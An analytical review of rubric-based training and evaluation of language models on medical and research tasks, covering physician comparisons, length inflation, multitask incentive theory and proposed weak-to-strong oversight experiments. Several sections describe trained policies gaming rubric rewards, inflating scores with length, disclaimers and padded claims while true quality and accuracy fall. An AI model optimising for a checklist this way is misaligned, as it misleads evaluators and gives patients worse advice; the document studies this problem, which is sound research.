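Newer models have scored even higher. *InclusionMed* (2026), an evaluation project outside OpenAI, ran 22 models on the same 525 conversations, with the same grader and eight answers per conversation. It assigns each conversation to exactly one of six kinds of medical expertise. GPT-6 Astra scored lowest on medical calculation, at 56.3, and highest on communication with patients, at 82.0. Its overall score must therefore be at least 56.3, well above the 43.7 that OpenAI reported for physicians. Claude Opus 5.5 scored at least 48.4 for every kind. *InclusionMed* did not collect new answers from physicians,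 so this comparison relies on OpenAI's figure.

### Rubrics on which models still fall short

Models score much lower on other rubrics. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) had practising clinicians write five difficult cases from their own specialties. For each case, a clinician drafted an ideal answer and turned it into 25 to 62 criteria weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and a second clinician reviewed them. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 47% of the available weight, GPT-5.4 earned 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 37%.

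The models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. Of the 108 critical criteria, 55 were met by none of the models. In one case, the patient's level of BNP, a hormone that rises in heart failure, had fallen from 1,240 to 680. All three models kept to the admission diagnosis of heart failure and did not use the fall as evidence against ongoing fluid overload. In another case, none of their answers included a clear instruction not to attempt resuscitation if a patient with a ruptured aorta lost cardiac output during transfer.

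Ismail and colleagues kept a case only if the three models averaged below 60% on it, which guaranteed low scores. The models scored 7% to 12% on one case, about a woman with pre-eclampsia, asthma and a twin pregnancy, and that case accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that no model met. Without it, the averages would be 56% for Claude, 46% for GPT-5.4 and 45% for Gemini.

The criteria may account for part of that case's difficulty. The central one concerned labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure that can narrow the airways. To meet it, an answer had to describe asthma as a relative reason to avoid the drug and weigh the risk against the benefit, but the models advised against the drug outright. Ismail and colleagues support their view with a study in which 18.5% of women with both conditions received labetalol intravenously when they gave birth. But most of the women did not, so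 a cautious physician might have failed this criterion too.

More importantly, the study has no physician baseline. The clinician who drafted the ideal answer behind the criteria would presumably score close to 100% with it, but a second specialist answering without seeing the criteria might not. On HealthBench Professional, physicians with unlimited time scored 43.7, so a model that scores 47% on a hard rubric is not necessarily below expert level.

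In PhysicianBench, another of the tests in *InclusionMed*, models must carry out a clinician's instructions in a simulated patient records system. The test has 100 cases and 670 checkpoints, and a model completes a case only if it passes every checkpoint. The ten models that ranked highest overall completed 33% to 62% of the cases. GPT-6 Astra, which did so well on written answers, completed 46%. Together the ten models failed only 912 of 6,700 checkpoints, or about 14%, so the strict pass rule accounts for much of the low completion rate. In practice, though, one wrong order can harm a patient. Again, there is no physician score for comparison.

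### What a higher score proves

A rubric score measures how much of a list an answer covers. In the liquorice case, suppose the physician who wrote the five criteria had first replied to the junior doctor between appointments, "Start amlodipine 5 mg once a day and check again in four weeks." That reply earns 13 of the 20 points, or 0.65. A model that adds a sentence on salt and another on warning signs earns 1.00. The model's answer is more useful, so it clears the single-author bar. But it contains nothing the physician did not know, and both answers miss the liquorice.

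A model can outscore experts more easily when the rubric combines points from several of them. Suppose three physicians each contribute eight points to a rubric. Two points are common to all three lists and the rest each appear on only one, so the rubric has 20 points. Each physician's own answer would earn 8 of the 20, or 40%. A model that included 12 would earn 60%, even though each of its points had occurred to at least one of the physicians. A gap as large as the one between ChatGPT for Clinicians and the physicians could therefore arise even if the model knew no more than the rubric's authors did collectively.

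The effect depends on how the authors merge their lists. If they kept only the two points that all three thought of, each physician would score 100% and no model could do better. A rubric built by consensus, as in RubricBench, therefore gives a model less room to outscore its authors than one that includes every contributor's suggestions.

No rubric score can show that an answer clears the pooled-knowledge bar, let alone the recognition bar, because every criterion came from the rubric's authors. The best models also fall well short of a full score. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, missing a large part of what the physicians had asked for, although some of those criteria may have reflected preferences rather than knowledge.

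Length also favours the models. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, collected answers from four to six clinicians for each question. Their answers averaged 94 words, compared with 200 to 500 for a typical model. HealthBench has nearly ten criteria per conversation, so a physician who wrote 94 words would have about nine words per criterion.

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from a team at the Korean internet company NAVER, measured how much length can inflate a score. The team trained a 31-billion-parameter model on rubrics written by another model, once with a judge that checked each criterion separately and once with a judge that gave one overall rating.

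| Reward during training | HealthBench Professional | After length adjustment | HealthBench Hard | After length adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each criterion separately | 68.3 | 44.6 | 56.2 | 3.8 |
| One overall rating | 64.1 | 53.5 | 50.5 | 31.9 |

Checking each criterion separately produced higher raw scores than giving a single rating, but the answers were about twice as long. After the scores were adjusted for length, it did worse on both tests, and much worse on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult HealthBench conversations. The team suggests that a judge giving one rating stops rewarding additional points in an answer once they no longer change its overall impression, while a checklist gives credit for each one.

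The finished model had the highest raw score on HealthBench Hard among the models compared, 51.5 against 42.3 for Claude Opus 5, but the order changed after length adjustment. The same report gives raw scores on HealthBench Professional of 69.2 for Claude Opus 5 and 66.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These cannot be compared with the physicians' 43.7 because the team used a different grader and omitted the benchmark's usual length adjustment.

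With that adjustment, length probably explains less of why physicians score below the models on HealthBench Professional than on the original HealthBench, which does not adjust for length. The adjustment does not remove the effect of an unfamiliar format, since, as OpenAI acknowledges, doctors do not normally answer medical questions with chat messages. The ten leading models in *InclusionMed* all did best on communication with patients, with a median of 69.1, compared with 55.5 on clinical decisions. Without physicians' scores for the same categories, there is no way to tell whether the models' lead comes mainly from communication or extends equally to medical judgement.

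### Who trained the models, and on what

OpenAI wrote the benchmarks, ran the comparisons with physicians and made the winning models. The rubrics and conversations are openly available, and the *InclusionMed* results suggest that the high scores do not depend on OpenAI running the test. But a company that designs a test decides which qualities count, and is likely to train its models toward them.

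There are signs of this in OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI says on a page about its healthcare products that feedback from more than 260 physicians in 60 countries has "directly informed model training". An OpenAI spokesperson told Becker's, a trade publication, that many of the physicians who helped develop ChatGPT Health, a related product, also took part in HealthBench (*The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*). According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians' feedback "becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria". That post describes the rubrics as a way to measure answers and does not specify whether they also serve as training rewards.

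If the models trained on rubrics written by the same physicians, they had practised for the test, while the physicians who supplied the comparison answers may never have seen a rubric of this kind. The physicians' lower scores would then partly reflect a lack of practice. If the models did not train on rubrics, their lead shows what language models can do on physicians' criteria, but it is not evidence about whether rubric training imposes a limit.

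*Cura 1T* (2026) suggests how much training toward a test can raise a model's score. Its developers started from the open model Kimi-K2.6, which scored 50.3 on HealthBench Professional and lost points mostly by leaving out things the rubrics required. They trained it to correct such omissions, and after further training the final model scored 66.2. One early round raised the average to 60.1 but sharply lowered the scores on a subset of cases, so they reversed it. The 15.9-point total gain is about as large as ChatGPT for Clinicians' lead over the physicians. According to the KMed team, the developers of Cura 1T used feedback from HealthBench itself to refine the training data and select the model. The gain may include real improvements in medical advice, but a test that guided the training cannot measure them reliably.

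### Comparisons without the rubric

One way to avoid these problems is to have experts compare answers without a checklist and without knowing who wrote them. Models mostly do better than individual physicians in these comparisons, as they do on the rubrics.

In the largest comparison, OpenAI asked physicians to write answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with answers from several models, across 3,500 reviewed responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on accuracy, completeness, communication and the other qualities assessed, and found fewer failures, such as missed warning signs, in its answers. Using a separate panel is better than grading with the rubric authors' own criteria. But OpenAI does not report whether the panel knew who had written each answer or whether its members had helped write rubrics,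 and the company was again judging its own model.

*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) describes a smaller test of an AI system for patients who have left hospital. In 85 cases within their own specialties, physicians rated answers from several versions of the system and from other physicians, without knowing the source of each answer. Every version scored higher than the physicians on both accuracy and completeness. The difference in accuracy was small, averaging 2.45 for the AI and 2.28 for the physicians, and several individual AI answers were less accurate than the physician's. Most of the advantage came from completeness, which is what a checklist rewards most directly.

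Reviewers do not seem to reward length for its own sake. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of advice for people with diabetes, three raters scored each answer. Within both the chatbot's answers and the clinicians' answers, longer ones did not receive significantly better ratings for overall quality. Raters found the clinicians' longer answers slightly less empathetic. This suggests that a fuller answer impresses experts when it adds something useful, though comparisons within each group cannot show how much length explains a difference between the groups.

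Physicians and language-model judges can agree on who wins but still rank the models differently, as they did with the versions of the system in *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*. Since such judges also supply the rewards in rubric training, the policy that earns the most reward may not be the one physicians would prefer.

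## What happens to qualities the rubric does not list

A policy can drift away from what physicians want even if its judge applies every criterion correctly, because a rubric covers only some of what makes an answer good. None of the physician's five items for the woman with high blood pressure addresses whether the reply is true throughout, easy to follow or free of padding. The necessary-condition reading holds only if training preserves these unlisted qualities, because an answer that meets every criterion but has become bloated or unreliable is no better than the rubric authors' own answers.

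### Rewarding the part that can be measured

Economists have studied this problem in workers' pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why employers so often pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to concentrate on the basic skills that tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and good writing and speaking.

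In a simplified version of their model, a worker gives $t_1$ units of attention to a measured task and $t_2$ to an unmeasured one. The worker earns a fixed wage $w$ plus a bonus $\alpha$ for each unit of the measured task. The cost of the work, $C$, depends only on the total attention, so the worker's gain is

$$w+\alpha t_1-C(t_1+t_2)$$

Moving one unit of attention from the unmeasured task to the measured one adds $\alpha$ to the gain without requiring more total attention. Any bonus, however small, will therefore lead a worker who cares only about this gain to abandon the unmeasured task. Without a bonus, the worker has no reason to neglect either task. The full model adds noisy measurements and workers who dislike risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract, and that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as competing activities become harder to measure.

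A policy has no effort to save, but a limit on the length of its answers creates the same competition. Suppose an answer has 400 words, of which $a$ cover points on the rubric. The rest go to things the rubric leaves out, such as the liquorice or how certain the advice is. If each use of words has diminishing returns, a simple choice for the reward $R$ and the true quality $Q$ is

$$R=\sqrt{a},\qquad Q=\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{400-a}$$

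| Words on listed points | Words on everything else | Reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 360 | 6.3 | 25.3 |
| 200 | 200 | 14.1 | 28.3 |
| 360 | 40 | 19.0 | 25.3 |
| 400 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The reward rises with each row of the table, but quality peaks at an even split and ends below its starting point. Moderate training therefore improves a policy that starts in the first row, while heavy training makes it worse.

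Giving unlisted qualities a small weight in the reward helps only a little. If the reward is $\sqrt{a}+\theta\sqrt{400-a}$, where $a$ is the number of words spent on listed qualities and $\theta$ is the weight on unlisted ones, the policy does best when the ratio of unlisted to listed words is $\theta^2$. With $\theta=1$, the reward matches true quality. With $\theta=0.5$, unlisted qualities get 20% of the words, and with $\theta=0.1$ they get about 1%.

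The tilting formula gives a more general condition, which doesn't depend on a word limit. Let $U$ be some unlisted quality of an answer, and let $\lambda=1/\beta$ measure how hard training optimises the reward. Differentiating the average of $U$ under the tilted probabilities gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[U]=\mathbb{E}_\lambda[UR]-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[U]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[R]=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(U,R)$$

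An unlisted quality therefore improves or declines depending on whether the policy's high-scoring answers tend to have it. The policy might get better at spotting the liquorice, because careful answers probably also meet more criteria. Its answers will probably get longer, because a longer answer has room for more of the listed points.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond* (2016), argues that an employer can protect a neglected task by paying more for it or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. He adds that weak incentives, or none, may be best when an important task is hard to measure. The equivalents in rubric training are adding criteria for the missing quality, or optimising less by stopping early or raising the penalty for drift from the starting model.

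### A policy that wins with the rubric and loses without it

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested how rubric training affects answers as a whole. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers but took no part in training. On medical answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria and GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%.

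They first looked for judge errors. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

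Both judges mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements, only implied the required claim, or addressed the right topic without making the specific claim. In the blood pressure case, such a judge might accept "keep an eye on her blood pressure" for the item that requires a date.

A better judge can correct these errors, but it cannot add what the rubric lacks. To find out how much was missing, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the policy trained in the strong-judge medical run with the base policy's answers on 500 prompts. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the base policy on 78.4% when they judged the same pairs without it.

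For the comparison without a rubric, the models also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The averages below come from those ratings, and the changes are subject to rounding.

| Quality | Base policy | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
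| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Each of the three models preferred the base policy on 68% to 73% of prompts. The other three runs showed the same pattern. The strong judge reduced the loss in overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four-fifths in science. But even in the strong-judge science run, which had the best result, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons without the rubric.

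The instructions to the judges explain some of the gap. Under the prompt without a rubric, the model judges had to rate conciseness separately, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. A physician with no such instructions might have minded the length less.

The trained policy's answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they contained more statements. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose along with the total number of claims. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through training, answers that met more presence-based criteria contained more claims and more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with meeting more of these criteria (−0.008). The extra errors still matter to a patient who acts on one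 of them. The medical audit by Rezaei and colleagues did find a higher share of false claims after GRPO, but in a run with the weaker judge.

### Criteria that ask for more and criteria that forbid

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the mix of criteria in the rubrics. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what each one checks. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which penalise errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%, and the remainder fitted neither group. The rubric in the blood pressure example is more balanced, with 14 of its 20 points for presence and 6 for a prohibition.

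Part of the cause is that a model's mistakes are hard to foresee, as Gunjal and colleagues also noted. The table shows how often the policy met each kind of criterion before and after the strong-judge medical run, with the absence-based criteria in the last two rows.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
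| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of items, such as three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Correctness that the judge must verify | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The policy learned medicine much more slowly than it learned general habits that make an answer look complete. Its largest gain was in disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer without knowing more about the case. Specific claims make up about half of the rubrics' weight and contain most of their medical knowledge, but the policy still missed two-thirds of them after training.

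On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, presence-based criteria hold 76.1% of the weight and absence-based ones 22.5%. The trained policy's answers lost less quality there. When the panel rated them without the rubric, ratings fell by 0.24 for overall quality and 0.42 for factual correctness, while completeness rose by 0.84. Mahmoud and colleagues say the smaller effects are consistent with HealthBench's better balance. But they evaluated the same policy, which had trained on the machine-written rubrics, so that balance can't explain why its answers lost less quality in ratings made without any rubric. A likelier reason is that its answers to HealthBench prompts grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether training on physicians' rubrics would do less harm.

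The experiment has several limitations. Language models wrote the training rubrics and made the final comparisons. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts, and it agreed with them about as well as human graders agree with one another in other studies. But that check covered verdicts on single criteria, not the overall ratings that the main result depends on. Each run used one random seed, and the links between presence-based criteria, length and errors are correlations.

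The policy was also far below expert level. It met 29.2% of the weighted criteria before training and 42.7% afterwards, too few for the knowledge in the rubrics to have limited it. The experiment is good evidence that rubric training can damage qualities the criteria omit, but it provides no evidence that such training limits a model to what the rubric authors know.

### Human experts and research plans

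Training on criteria taken from papers has also produced answers that human experts prefer overall. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to plan research projects, using 6,872 goals from machine learning papers and a frozen copy of the base model as the judge. From each paper, Llama-4-Maverick extracted a research goal, criteria for a good plan and a summary of the paper's solution. Claude-4-Sonnet then chose the best examples and reduced each rubric to ten criteria.

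Goel and colleagues guarded against the problems that Mahmoud and colleagues later found. They penalized plans longer than 750 words, though the policy could reason at any length beforehand. The judge also counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan followed all seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws and wasting no effort.

Twenty-five machine learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, then compared plans from the trained and base policies for 100 new goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes allotted per judgement. On average, they scored the trained policy's plans 7.89 out of 10 and the base policy's 7.31.

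| Question for the experts | Share preferring the trained policy's plan |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the goal's requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which investigates the question more soundly? | 72.5% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

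The gains and losses resemble those in the 400-word example. The plans covered more requirements but became harder to carry out, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they grew "more complicated after training". But the experts judged the trade worthwhile in this case. In the 33 cases where all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained policy's plan 31 times.

The plans became less feasible even though one of the seven guidelines asked for plans that save cost and effort. The frozen judge rated the plans as improving on this point during training, but Claude-4-Sonnet, a stronger grader outside the training loop, rated them as getting worse. Listing a quality therefore gives little protection if the judge cannot measure it, which is the situation Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

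The two graders' overall scores also began to diverge after about 120 steps. Goel and colleagues used the policy from step 100, which amounts to the weaker incentive that Holmström recommends. A larger penalty for drifting from the base policy would also weaken the incentive, but in trials with a 4-billion-parameter policy, adding the penalty lowered the share of criteria that Claude-4-Sonnet judged the plans to meet from 29.7% to 23.3%. Dropping the general guidelines lowered the share to 19.8%.

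These results are hard to compare with those of Mahmoud and colleagues because the studies differ in many ways. One study capped length, stopped early, applied general guidelines, trained a larger model and had human experts judge research plans. The other did none of these things and had language models judge medical advice. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ.

The experts' preference for the trained model's plans also does not settle whether rubric training can take a model beyond the rubrics' source. The experts compared those plans only with the base model's, not with the plans of the researchers whose papers supplied the criteria. Goel and colleagues describe the training as bringing out abilities the model already had.

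In Goel and colleagues' study, the trained 4-billion-parameter policy met 29.7% of the criteria under Claude-4-Sonnet's strict grading, while the reference solutions met 24.1%. This is weak evidence that the policy exceeded the work of the researchers who wrote the original papers, because the reference solutions were poor summaries of those papers. Llama-4-Maverick wrote them, and Goel and colleagues found them vague and lacking important details. Training the same small policy to imitate the summaries reduced its score from 12.0% to 3.4%.

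### When every good answer earns full marks

Unlisted qualities matter most when the best answers differ only in those qualities, because the rubric then gives those answers the same score. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang et al.) found that mistakes in ranking the best answers do the most damage, and the tilting formula shows why. It multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is the answer's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000 for a reward of 1, 148 for a reward of 0.5 and 1 for a reward of 0. Almost all the probability ends up on answers with rewards near the top, so the order of the poor answers hardly matters.

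They make this exact by measuring true quality as an answer's rank among the base policy's own answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. They assume that the reward spreads answers evenly over the same scale but may put them in the wrong order. Let $h(u)$ be the true quality of an answer with reward $u$. The trained policy's average quality is then a weighted mean of $h$, with weights $m(u)$ that grow steeply towards the top of the scale:

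$$\int_0^1 h(u)\,m(u)\,du,\qquad m(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

The order does not change how far the policy drifts from the base policy, so a bad ordering gives worse answers for the same drift. The table applies the formula to several cases. The last row is instead calculated from the tilted probabilities, because tied answers do not spread evenly over the scale.

| What the reward gets wrong | Average quality, $\beta=0.1$ | Average quality as $\beta$ approaches 0 |
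|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| It ranks the worst 40% in reverse order | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| It ranks the best 40% in reverse order | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| It gives the best 40% the same full marks | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The average is 0.50 before training, so even a rubric that gives good and excellent answers the same score brings a large improvement. But because the best 40% of answers all get full marks, training can't raise the average above 0.80, the midpoint of that group, however hard it optimises. As in the first worked example, this limit depends on the criteria and on the base policy's passing answers, so it could be above or below the rubric authors' level.

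Rubrics are much worse at separating strong answers than weak ones. Zhang and colleagues checked whether rubrics favoured the same answer as GPT-4.1 in pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. Rubrics written from the prompt alone did so for 66.2% of pairs from the weak Qwen3-8B-Base and 40.3% of pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Ties counted as wrong, so 40.3% doesn't necessarily mean that the rubrics did worse than a coin toss. Refining the rubrics with four pairs of strong answers raised the 40.3% to 49.2%. In long training runs, policies trained on the unrefined rubrics reached their best HealthBench scores early and then declined quickly. Refining the rubrics with several varied pairs delayed the decline.

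Answers can also tie on a single criterion. *RuACT* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-4B trained on medical prompts, with eight sampled answers per prompt, all eight met the criterion in 35.69% of cases. A criterion that every answer meets drops out of the GRPO update. In a separate test on the base policy, a judge using a finer scale found differences in quality in 71% of the criteria that every answer had met.

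*RuACT* splits such a criterion into narrower ones and gives them half of its weight. A model proposes them, and the method keeps only those that some of the sampled answers meet and others fail. On new answers, this raised the share of pairs with different rewards from 65.92% to 88.85%. The rewards also matched an independent judge's ranking slightly more often, up from 57.74% to 60.77%. Breaking ties is much easier than breaking them in favour of the better answer. When the researchers shuffled the narrower criteria, the rewards separated even more pairs (90.44%) but matched the judge less often (53.62%).

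Splitting a criterion also makes the rubric more precise only about qualities it already covers. For the woman with high blood pressure, the follow-up item could be split into separate checks on the date, the number of readings and the result that should prompt a change of treatment. Two answers that both set a date might then earn different rewards, but neither would earn anything for mentioning the liquorice.

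## Experiments that could tell the two readings apart

Both readings predict that a policy's rubric score will rise during training, one because its answers are getting better and the other because they are getting closer to the rubric authors' own. A policy that only pads its answers with easy points will also score higher. So even a large rise in score can't show which reading is right.

A rising score on one set of rubric criteria can hide a decline on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-4B that was trained with rubric rewards on medical prompts and tested on HealthBench. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria written for each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set that physicians had agreed on and that played no part in training. The same judge applied both sets. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever,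 the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

To tell the two readings apart, we need a measure of quality that the rubric authors did not write. Even the physicians' agreed criteria are not ideal, because they give no credit for going beyond what physicians know. Leike's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes two better kinds of measure: outcomes, such as what happens when a program runs, and the judgement of people who know more about the task than the supervisors do. He warns that both will become unavailable, because eventually there will be no better-qualified person to hire, and because nobody wants to carry out an agent's plan to see whether it harms someone. In medicine and law, both are still available for many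 questions.

The same HealthBench experiment shows a confound that affects every design below. The reported cause of the loss is the way the criteria were added up, which let easy points make up for a missed decision. Grouping the same criteria, word for word, and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group recovered about a third of the loss. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none. A policy can therefore get worse under a rubric for reasons unrelated to what the rubric authors know, so each experiment should use at least two ways of combining the criteria.

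No one appears to have run any of the following five designs in full, though several published experiments come close to one or another.

| Design | What it measures | Prediction if criteria are necessary conditions | Prediction if criteria are targets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker authors write rubrics for a stronger policy | Accuracy on answers hidden from training | Rises above the base policy's | Falls towards the authors' | Proposal; run with other kinds of weak supervision |
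| Authors at several levels of competence | Final accuracy against the authors' own | Flat, or rising gently, and above the weakest authors | Equal to the authors' at every level | Partly run, without a measure of the authors' competence |
| A conventional mistake planted in some rubrics | How often the mistake appears, and on which prompts | Appears only on the planted topic | Other conventional mistakes increase too | Proposal; run with biases planted in the judge |
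| Rubrics written from guidelines since reversed | How often the policy gives the current advice | Lost only where a criterion states the old advice | Lost across the topic and on related ones | Proposal |
| Blind ranking of answers that pass | Rank given by stronger experts or by outcomes | Passing answers stay as good after training, and beat answers that miss a criterion | Some of the best answers miss a criterion, and training makes them rare | Proposal |

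### Weaker authors and a stronger policy

In "The Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models" (2021), Ajeya Cotra suggested studying tasks at which a model is better than some people and worse than others. The less able people train the model, and the more able people check the result. This is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in "Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models" (2022). Participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant, and did better than either they or the assistant did alone. An answer key replaced the more able group. The experiment shows that people can get better answers out of a model that outperforms them. Because the participants did not train the assistant, it doesn't show that they can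 train a model to give those answers unprompted.

Medical students could write rubrics for cases in which surgery or a biopsy later settled the diagnosis. Researchers would use these rubrics to train a model that already diagnoses such cases better than the students do. Neither the students nor the judge would see the confirmed diagnoses, which the researchers would use only for the final evaluation.

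Suppose, with invented figures, that the students are right in 50% of cases, the base policy in 60%, and a copy of the policy trained directly on the confirmed diagnoses in 80%. If the policy trained on the students' rubrics scored 75%, that would support the necessary-condition reading, while a score of 52% would support the target reading. A score of 62% would beat the students by 12 points but mean little, since the base policy already beat them by 10. The trained policy should therefore be compared with the base policy, which would score 33% on the gap-recovered measure from weak-to-strong research before any training.

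The main confound is the judge. If a criterion reads "names the most likely cause", a judge that knows more medicine than the students will supply the knowledge they lack. Using a judge no better than the students avoids this, but a weak judge can itself make the policy worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automated checking, reports a case in which judges that were right 81% of the time or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. To separate the effect of a weak judge from the effect of the students' rubrics, the researchers could train a second policy with the same judge but with rubrics written by specialists.

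*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment in which a strong model answers a question, a weaker model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the weak model alone solved 40% on the first attempt and the strong model alone solved 71.7%. With the weak model's comments, the strong model solved 75%, or two more problems. On a test of following instructions, with a different pair of models, the strong model's score rose from 61.6% on the first attempt to 72.1% after it revised its answers using comments. The strong model had no chance to revise when working alone, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than the comments.

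Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as though it had received the comments. Its average accuracy on 121 held-out science questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% at the best point in training but fell back to 39.3% by the end. On the instruction test, it rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and stayed there. But training relied on the true answers, because the method kept a comment only if the revised answer was correct. Using only a rubric to decide which comments to keep would make this a real sandwiching experiment.

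Even a clear success would not show what happens on tasks that have no hidden answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists three conditions for training on a checkable task to carry over to an uncheckable one: success on the first must reliably indicate success on the second, that link must survive the move from training to use, and the skill must transfer. All three may fail when a model trained on diagnoses that a biopsy can confirm gives advice on how to live with an illness.

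### Authors at several levels of competence

Sandwiching uses one group of rubric authors. With several groups, researchers could see how the trained policy's quality changes with the authors' competence. They would first measure the competence of four groups, from first-year students to specialists, on test questions with known answers. Each group would then write rubrics for the same training prompts. The researchers would train four copies of one base policy, each on a different group's rubrics, and test all four on the same questions the groups answered.

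The figures in this table are invented. The base policy is right on 60% of the questions before training.

| Authors' own accuracy | Strict cap | Cap, but no loss of earlier ability | Authors matter, no cap | Authors do not matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 60% | 66% | 78% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 70% | 78% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 74% | 78% |
| 85% | 85% | 85% | 78% | 78% |
| Slope | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

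The slope is the number of points the policy gains for each point of author competence. A flat line would mean that the authors impose no cap. A slope of 1 would not be enough to show a cap, because every policy could beat its authors by the same margin. If the four policies finished at 52%, 67%, 82% and 97%, for example, the slope would be 1, but each policy would have beaten its authors by 12 points.

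The weaker authors' rubrics provide most of the information, because the two kinds of cap give identical results for the two strongest groups. The groups at 40% and 55% know less than the base policy, so only their rubrics show whether training makes a policy worse, leaves it unchanged or still improves it.

With a 500-question test, each score would have a standard error of about 2 points. If repeated training runs also differed by about 3 points, the standard error of the slope would be roughly 0.11. That would easily distinguish a slope of 0 from a slope of 1, but a slope of 0.27 would be only about two and a half standard errors from zero, so the experiment would need several runs for each group.

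The main confound is that more competent authors may also write better criteria. A specialist's list may be longer and clearer, and the judge may apply it more accurately. An experiment could hold writing skill constant by giving the same writers different amounts of information. Gunjal and colleagues came close to this by having models write rubrics with and without a reference answer. They also fine-tuned the base policy on expert answers, and it reached only 20.4%, well below the policies trained on either kind of rubric. Repeating this comparison at every level of author competence would be useful, because the ceiling for a model trained to imitate answers is known in theory. But these scores are based on physicians' criteria, and nobody measured how well the rubric writers could answer the questions themselves.

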